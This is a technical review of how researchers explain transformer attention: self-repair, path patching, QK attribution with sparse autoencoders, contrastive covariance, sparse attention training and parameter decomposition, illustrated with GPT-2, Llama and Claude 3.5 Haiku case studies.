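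McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the direct effect of each later layer changed. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

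Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a model so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that training itself may sometimes break parts of a network, which would reward having a backup, but they call this conjecture.

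When a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text, the rest of the model can compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mainly in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

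Not all of this requires another head to react. Before producing the logits, the model divides the final vector by its size, and removing a head often makes that vector smaller. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the sizes before and after ablation, and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect. If no later layer reacts, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta D$$

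If the original logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and $\Delta D$ is -0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in size offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling effect can be especially strong when a researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, which is another reason to use an average or a resampled output instead.

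Copy suppression accounts for part of the rest. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more when the copying stops.

Because of self-repair, a head can contribute to an answer even if ablating it barely changes that answer. A developer who wants to know whether disabling a head will change the model's answers needs the total effect, and a small one is correct when backup heads compensate. Explaining what produced the answer on the original run also requires the direct effect, because the backup heads did little on that run. Direct effects can miss contributions too, since early layers in McGrath and colleagues' model had large total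 effects but almost no direct ones. If a head attends strongly to a relevant word and ablating it changes nothing, a developer can then ablate it together with later heads that attend to the same word.

### What caused the attention

Path patching identified the heads that influence the name mover heads, but it required a second set of prompts and a separate run for each candidate. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for such causes within a single forward pass. When a head attends from one position to another, they search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions those components write to, without which the head would not have attended there.

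The softmax makes it hard to share out responsibility for an attention weight, so they replace the weight with a simpler quantity. For $n$ available keys, it is the pair's score minus the average of the other scores:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m \neq j} s_{im}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first key has $r = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If a key's attention weight is above the even share of $1/n$, its $r$ is positive. Because $r$ is also a sum, Franco and Crovella can divide it among the components that wrote to the two positions. They take the candidate directions from a standard factorisation of the QK matrix. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this factorisation to find signals between heads in GPT-2.

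Repeating this for each head found produces a circuit for one prompt. To check the signals they had found, the researchers intervened on them, which affected the models' performance on the task even though the residual stream vectors barely changed. They also found signals that direct a head's attention to the first token, which suggests that the rest of the model can control when a head is inactive.

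A later version of the method showed that the first, because it used a simplified score, had included many components that the attention did not depend on. Franco and colleagues returned to the softmax weight itself and removed signals, most important first, until the weight fell below a threshold. On the task with two names, the average circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 205 components to 85, and from 639 connections to 154. In Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215.

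The new circuits also varied with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, they depended strongly on which name came first, so a diagram averaged over many sentences may not describe the circuit for the particular sentence a developer is debugging.

The method identifies what causes attention, but not how that attention affects the output. Tracing starts at components that directly affect the answer, so the query-key pairs it follows are at least on a path to the output. Testing whether the output would change without one of those pairs still requires a knockout or an ablation.

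### Raising attention to function words

The studies of GPT-2 intervened on particular heads. Dangal and Shakya instead changed attention everywhere at once, to test whether average attention weights say anything about how well a model uses its context. They suspected that function words, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, help to carry information across a sentence. If so, more attention to them should improve predictions. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function word, in every head and layer:

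$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + \delta_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im} + \delta_m}}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function word and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 2$, the largest value tested, average attention to function words five tokens back increased by 16% to 24%. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, it rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

No model improved overall. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

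Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not determine how well it uses its context. Their evidence is limited because all the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and the two LLaMA models had only two random seeds each. They also verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They acknowledge that the attention sink could have absorbed the bias at those longer distances.

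The increase is also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's weight by 7.4 relative to any word without the bias. If function words held 20% of a row's weight beforehand, each of their weights should more than triple. A rise of about 21% would fit a row where they already held 80%, but that is hard to reconcile with how much weight these models put on the first token.

A more basic problem is that the bias treats all heads alike. In GPT-2 small, it would draw some attention away from "Mary" both in the name movers and in the heads that oppose them, so gains in some heads could cancel losses in others. The experiment is reasonable evidence that raising attention to function words in every head does not improve a model, but it does not show whether attention to a particular comma matters in a particular head.

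Dangal and Shakya offer another explanation, which is that function words help through the content of their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. In GPT-2, inserting commas at clause boundaries reduced the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words reduced it by 0.029. However, the content words were inserted at random positions, so the difference may be due to position as well as the kind of word. In addition, later positions can use a comma's vector only by attending to it, so the effects of its content and of the attention it receives are hard to separate.

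### A retrieval test that fits the rejected prediction

Dangal and Shakya's other argument is about how attention declines with distance. If this decline limits what a model can retrieve, a model whose attention declines more steeply should retrieve less. To test this, they gave models four sentences about people with invented names, followed by a cue for one of the people. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. They ran 200 trials at each distance.

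| Model | Fall in average attention from distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 10 | Success at distance 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

LLaMA's attention falls more steeply than OPT's and its retrieval is worse, as predicted. GPT-2 fits the same pattern, with the steepest fall and the worst retrieval of the three. The paper nevertheless describes the contrast between LLaMA and OPT as running in the opposite direction, and presents it as its strongest evidence against the prediction.

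Three models are too few to establish that the prediction is right, and these three differ in size, training data and how they encode position. GPT-2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the others and scored below chance at every distance, so it may be unable to do the task.

The table contains a better argument for Dangal and Shakya's conclusion. LLaMA and OPT both retrieved names more successfully at distance 80 than at distance 10, even though average attention was far lower at 80. If retrieval simply rose with average attention, both models would have done better at distance 10. As the researchers point out, though, increasing the distance to the target also changed the spacing between the facts, which confounds the comparison.

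### When a pair is causal

The interventions in GPT-2 suggest treating a query-key pair as causal for an answer if blocking it in that head, on that prompt, changes the answer's logit by clearly more than blocking other pairs with similar weights. If the change is small, the pair may still have contributed on the original run. Blocking it together with pairs in other heads that could supply the same information can test this. Patching can then show what information the pair carried. For the final "to" and the second "John", it was which name to avoid, which the two tokens alone do not show.

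Attention averaged over heads can't meet this standard. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, but they add only 0.012 to the average over all 144 heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also raise that average by attending to "Mary", although they make the model less likely to predict "Mary".

Averaging attention over texts can also mislead. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* reports that a head's average attention to a linguistic relation does not necessarily match the model's performance.

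An input position that receives a lot of attention does not always have a large effect on a model's output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer that takes a list of numbers as input and is trained on a problem in number theory. The entries at positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across the layers, but patching had the largest effect at position 31, which received almost no attention. Position 13 came second in the patching test, and position 11 was not among the top ten. The attention weights did correctly show that prime-numbered positions mattered in general.

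Testing heads individually avoids these averages, but the results still depend on context. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. (2025) trained a gate for every head and classified each head by whether it helps with a task, interferes with it or makes no difference. They found that models contain several small groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A label such as "irrelevant" therefore applies to a head only within a particular combination of active heads.

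Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested attention heads in groups. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answers. They selected heads by two criteria together: how much of the shift disappeared when they ablated the group, and how well patching the group's average outputs between prompts reproduced it. Ablating groups of 1 to 12 of the model's 384 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the shift. The groups still influenced the model's preference on counts that had not been used to select them, and on questions in ordinary language about which of two claims had more reports behind it.

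## Why a head attends where it does: breaking the score into features

Blocking a query-key pair can show that it affected the answer, but not which property of the two positions made the head attend there. Plotting the attention pattern does not show this either, although *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit "already legible" because anyone can make such a plot, and considers only the OV circuit opaque. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers and head 10.7 attend to "Mary" for different reasons. To tell such cases apart, researchers split the attention score into parts that they can name.

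### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are usually too ambiguous to serve as these parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the". Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one identifiable property. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

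$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im} f_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $z_{im}$ is how strongly that feature is active at position $i$. The bias $b$ is the same at every position, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ is what the dictionary does not capture. Training rewards a small error and few active features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a label such as "name of an aunt or uncle" is an interpretation.

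### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues substitute this sum into the formula for the attention score. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query position's vector when the key position's vector stays fixed, and the other way round. Multiplying out the two sums therefore gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \Big( \sum_{m,n} z_{im} \, z_{jn} \; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n \; + \; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon \Big)$$

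Suppose features A and B are active at the query position with strengths 2 and 1, and features C and D are active at the key position with strengths 3 and 1. With made-up values for how well the head matches each pair, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the terms are:

| Query feature | Key feature | Product of strengths | Match in this head | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
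| A | D | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | C | 3 | -0.4 | -1.2 |
| B | D | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total is 2.2. We could not tell from the score alone that A and C account for the attention, or that B reduced it. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution, and list the terms by size with their feature labels. Dar and colleagues had similarly expanded the score over pairs of vocabulary items, but features can also represent context that earlier layers have added.

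The terms that involve the bias can also be interpreted. If the query's bias strongly matches a key feature, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the query is. The error terms have no label, so a score that comes mostly from them remains unexplained. Rotary position embeddings also complicate the analysis, because no feature in the residual stream represents the distance between positions. Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to cover this.

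### Head loadings

A model has many heads, and QK attribution does not show which of them are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues choose them using an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Earlier graphs treated the attention weights as constants. For the Aunt Sally text, such a graph linked the "Sally" features directly to the answer "Sally" but did not explain why the model attended to that word.

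The new graphs record how much of each link passes through each head. For a feature $n$ at position $j$ and a feature $m$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z'_{im} \, z_{jn} \left( f_m'^{\top} \, W_O^h W_V^h \, f_n \right) a^h_{ij}$$

where the primes mark the next layer's dictionary. The bracket measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one, and the last factor is the attention weight. A head therefore has a large loading only if it attended to the position and also moved the relevant information.

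This calculation is practical only between neighbouring layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all, so there are $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which divides each route into single steps. With this method, however, influence through the feed-forward layers is no longer linear, so that part of the graph may hold only for the prompt being studied.

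Head loadings connect the attention to the output along the paths in the graph. They measure direct contributions with the attention weights held fixed, so they don't show what would happen if the head attended elsewhere. To test that, the researchers used steering, running the model again with a feature made stronger or weaker.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally text, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The breakdown of their scores suggests that they follow two overlapping rules, one that matches names in general and one that matches names of aunts and uncles in particular.

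To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally". They changed it only where these heads compute their scores, so the rest of the model still received the original vector. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally adjust their attention to compensate (self-repair).

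The mechanism also depends on an earlier step, in which the first "Sally" attends to the "Aunt" before it. The largest terms in the attention score for this step pair a "first name" feature at the query with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the key. In a printout of the attention weights, the same step looks like a previous-token head. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis but expect it to matter too, so the head may use both position and these features.

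In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", one score contains two matches. A "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature at "Sue", and aunt-name features at the two positions also match each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak. The table of contributions therefore has a rank of at least 2, where rank is the number of independent matches needed to build the table. Either match could put "Sue" near the top of a list of pairs, so we can't tell from the weight which one the model relied on.

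In the multiple-choice example, the question is which year the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The model answers "B", and the heads that help produce this answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens. Part of the attention score comes from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on option B and injected it into option A or C, and the model's answer changed in ways that supported their account.

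Here the breakdown lets a developer separate two kinds of error. If the "correct answer" feature is active on the wrong option, the mistake happened before these heads ran. If the feature is active on the right option but the heads attend elsewhere, the problem is in the attention. The graph only partly explained how the feature arose. The feature depended on features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

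The third case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one. They did not find clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. They call these concordance and discordance heads:

| Features | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
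|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" and "banana" | Positive | Negative |
| "Red" and "banana" | Negative | Positive |

A concordance head's output then indicates that the property is plausible, while a discordance head's output indicates that the statement is wrong. Attention from a colour to "banana" can therefore support either answer.

In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several checks must succeed before the model accepts a statement.

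The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", the query had a feature for numbers that go up in steps of five, which matched "5" in the concordance heads and "6" in the discordance heads. The model again seemed to check a property of the sum without first calculating the answer.

### Explaining why one key won

These breakdowns explain a score, while the attention weight depends on competition in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every key, including negative ones, but had no automatic way to pick out the terms that kept the head from attending elsewhere. One can compare two chosen keys, $j$ and $k$, by subtracting their breakdowns. Apart from the bias and error terms,

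$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} z_{im} \left( z_{jn} - z_{kn} \right) f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n$$

Subtracting one key's score from another's cancels whatever the two keys share. If "Sally" and another name in the text match a general name feature equally well, that feature helps explain why the head attended to names, but not why it attended more to "Sally". The developer still has to decide which other key to compare.

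Franco and colleagues' tracing method accounts for competition between keys because it works with the softmax weight itself. It also doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, but without one, its signals have no labels.

To label the signals, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. A language-model judge then checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. On the task with two names, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass, since a vague description can fit better than chance, yet most signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, failed it. Finding the cause of an attention weight therefore does not guarantee that anyone can describe it.

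### A rhyme, an answer and an odd one out

Luger and colleagues built QK attribution into HeadVis with a dictionary of 10 million features. They used it on heads whose attention patterns were hard to interpret.

One of these heads attended from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The breakdown paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. There was no earlier "gleam", so the head was matching a rhyme instead of a repeated token, as an ordinary induction head would. Its OV circuit worked in the usual way, using the line break it had found to promote another. Other heads matched translations, antonyms, corresponding items in two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

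The answer-selection head from the multiple-choice case was harder to describe. Its strongest examples in ordinary text included a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions, and each kind of example activated a different set of features. Across these examples, the key marked content as relevant, and the query indicated that the model was about to produce content with the same mark.

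To test whether this was one behaviour or many, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found other features that mark relevant content, which were almost unrelated in the residual stream but treated as similar by the head. When they did the same for the years in the line-width head, the neighbours were all about years. They think the answer-selection head has a single, very general behaviour, but they are not sure, and their description of it is too loose to check every example against.

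The third head attends to the item that doesn't belong. From "Madrid", it attended more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

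With the averages subtracted from the head's query and key vectors, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities. Their mean cosine similarity was -0.47, on a scale from -1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For cities elsewhere, the mean was 0.01. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the relationship. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

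The same head attended from "Ivory" to "a", with a weight of 0.87, in the text about Zambia. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a". The earlier head that wrote the Zambian feature had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, cut the weight to 0.10, almost as low as when "Zambia" replaced it.

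A developer who removed the word "a" because it looked like a source of confusion would therefore be changing the wrong part of the text. But a clash between countries does not fully explain the weight of 0.87. When each of the other 51 African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the median weight was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below the original. Some of the head's examples in ordinary text had nothing to do with places, so same-set suppression is probably only part of what it does.

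### Contrastive covariance

A breakdown based on a sparse autoencoder can use only the features in the autoencoder's dictionary. Lee and colleagues' contrastive covariance method (ICML 2026) avoids the dictionary by starting from a property the researchers already suspect matters, such as whether an item is a fruit.

The method compares keys that match the query on the chosen property with keys that do not, while keeping everything else the same on average. Let $q$ and $k$ be the query and key vectors of a head. The contrastive covariance is

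$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[ q k^\top \mid \text{match} \right] - \mathbb{E}\left[ q k^\top \mid \text{no match} \right]$$

Each $qk^\top$ is a table of the products between every query entry and every key entry. Suppose a head has two dimensions. The first entry of each vector is 1 for fruit and -1 for animals, and the second is 1 or -1 at random. When the categories match, the average product of the first entries is 1, and when they differ it is -1. All the other products average 0 in both cases, so

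$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the dimension that carries the category remains. In a real head, the property may lie in any direction, so the researchers apply a singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$, which gives pairs of query and key directions ordered by importance. They define the property's rank as the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta C$.

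Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads that they had trained to match two hidden variables. It recovered the correct ranks when the head had enough dimensions for both variables. When they swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both variables, all the attention moved from one key to the other. With too few dimensions, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

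They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama, for heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories had rank 1, which gave five directions. Swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping their coordinates along five random directions moved far less. Even the first swap left some of the attention in place, so the heads must also use something not captured by the five directions.

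Another test used statements such as "the jam is in box Z", nine to a prompt, followed by a question about one of the items. A model can find the right box by the item's place in the order or by the word "jam" itself. The order feature usually had rank 2 or 3, and the word-identity feature had rank 9 or 10. Changing either feature in the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The directions for order also worked on items the researchers had not used to find them.

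With these directions, Lee and colleagues split a head's scores into a part for order, a part for word identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the word-identity part favoured another. The softmax can hide such mistakes when the correct box still has the highest total score, so the breakdown might warn a developer of an error that a slightly different prompt would expose. If the two sets of directions overlap, the split is partly arbitrary, because the shared part goes to whichever set the researcher removes first.

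The size of the remainder shows how much of the score the chosen properties leave unexplained, but not what accounts for the rest. Contrastive covariance is therefore best for testing a specific hypothesis, while QK attribution can find a cause nobody had thought of, like the Zambian feature.

### Rules for a whole head

QK attribution explains one query-key pair at a time and, as we saw with the year head, explaining individual pairs correctly may not reveal where a behaviour stops. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead looked for rules that hold across texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they searched for pairs of input features where one attracts attention from the other and also promotes the output feature.

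The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "a Canadian city … speaks", which promotes "English". One feature in the first layer responds to "If … then", and describing it takes little more than that rule. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was completely inactive.

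Other rules depend on a word being absent. If "Montreal" appears before "speaks", it can draw attention away from other cities and lower the score for "English". Friedman and colleagues found such rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. One feature responded to the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appeared in the text. When they added one to four copies of a distracting word to texts that activated a feature, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that became more active the more often "games" appeared.

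Absence rules are hard to find from a list of top pairs. The strongest examples of the web-address feature would not contain "twitter", so a developer reading them would have no reason to suspect that the word matters. A developer can look for these rules by searching for keys that match the query better than the expected key but lower the output feature.

### Training a model to attend less

Another way to make attention easier to explain is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every query-key pair a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

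$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij} \, a_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

The probability that a gate opens depends on the dot product of the query and the key. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, while a constraint keeps the prediction loss close to a target. The constraint matters because a fixed penalty could make attention sparse by damaging the model.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its query-key pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, that is fewer than ten pairs per head. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 before the extra training, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25.

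The circuits also became smaller. On a task that required copying a letter from a repeated string, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the links between features in ten attribution graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the link from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The keys of these heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found a similar combination when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "petit" in French. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, Claude began giving synonyms of "small".

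A list of top pairs from the sparse model is much shorter, and a pair with a closed gate moves no information directly. But the softmax still includes keys with closed gates, so they can reduce the weights of keys with open gates. Draye and colleagues say that sparse circuits are not complete explanations.

For debugging, it matters more whether the explanation describes the original model or the sparse one. Wen and colleagues' bracket experiments showed that models with nearly the same performance can attend in very different ways. The sparse GPT-2 is likely to resemble the original somewhat because it started from the same parameters, but its extra training favored simpler circuits. Those circuits are good evidence about the original only where a test on the original agrees. A developer who can deploy the sparse version avoids this problem.

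### When a single head is the wrong unit

QK attribution and contrastive covariance both work on one head at a time, which is awkward if most heads have several roles, as the line-width head does. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) studied every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can perform several roles on its own, because it can write the output for each in a different direction and later layers can distinguish them.

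The opposite problem is a behaviour that spans several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a clear case by decomposing the parameters of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each query and key matrix as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few are needed on any input. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of components, much as it is with features, and the formula includes the rotation that encodes position.

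In the model's second layer, a single pair of components, one for queries and one for keys, favours recent tokens in several heads. One head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so someone reading only its pattern would call it the previous-token head. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query components had no comparable effect. The heads mostly read different parts of the vectors they attend to, so each may copy a different part of the same token's information.

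Luger and colleagues had written that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. This case nearly qualifies, but the main head's pattern can be understood on its own. It still shows that explaining one head can leave much of a behaviour unexplained.

Another advantage of parameter components over features is that the number in use depends less on the number allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are feature dictionaries for feed-forward layers, used almost all the features they were allowed and split existing features into narrower ones. The number of causes in a feature-based explanation can therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

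*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied a similar decomposition to head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Three query-side components for prepositions and verbs and one key-side component for names contributed most, and ablating them shifted the attention. Head 8.6, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, contributed most to those query components. Some components were too broad, however, and in other heads on the same task the method could not isolate interactions specific to "John" or "Mary".

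### Interactions with many dimensions

Even a head with one function may need a long explanation, because a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys can combine up to 64 independent matches in its score. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the heads of a layer with thousands of smaller ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Each smaller head writes its output along a single direction. This separates unrelated behaviours and can bring together a behaviour that several of the original heads share.

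Luger and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the method. It splits a general behaviour such as copying into many small heads, because copying has to write many different tokens, and these heads might make more sense as one. The query-key side of each small head also remains high-dimensional, so it is no easier to explain why the head attends where it does. They suggest that most behaviours might need only 2 to 6 dimensions, a number researchers have interpreted before. But the word-identity match in Llama already needs 9 or 10, and the answer-selection head may need more.

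A developer may have less to explain when debugging only one prompt. In the three tasks that Franco and colleagues traced, most signals used a single direction of a head's QK matrix. A head that takes dozens of directions to describe across all text may therefore use only a few on the prompt where the model failed.
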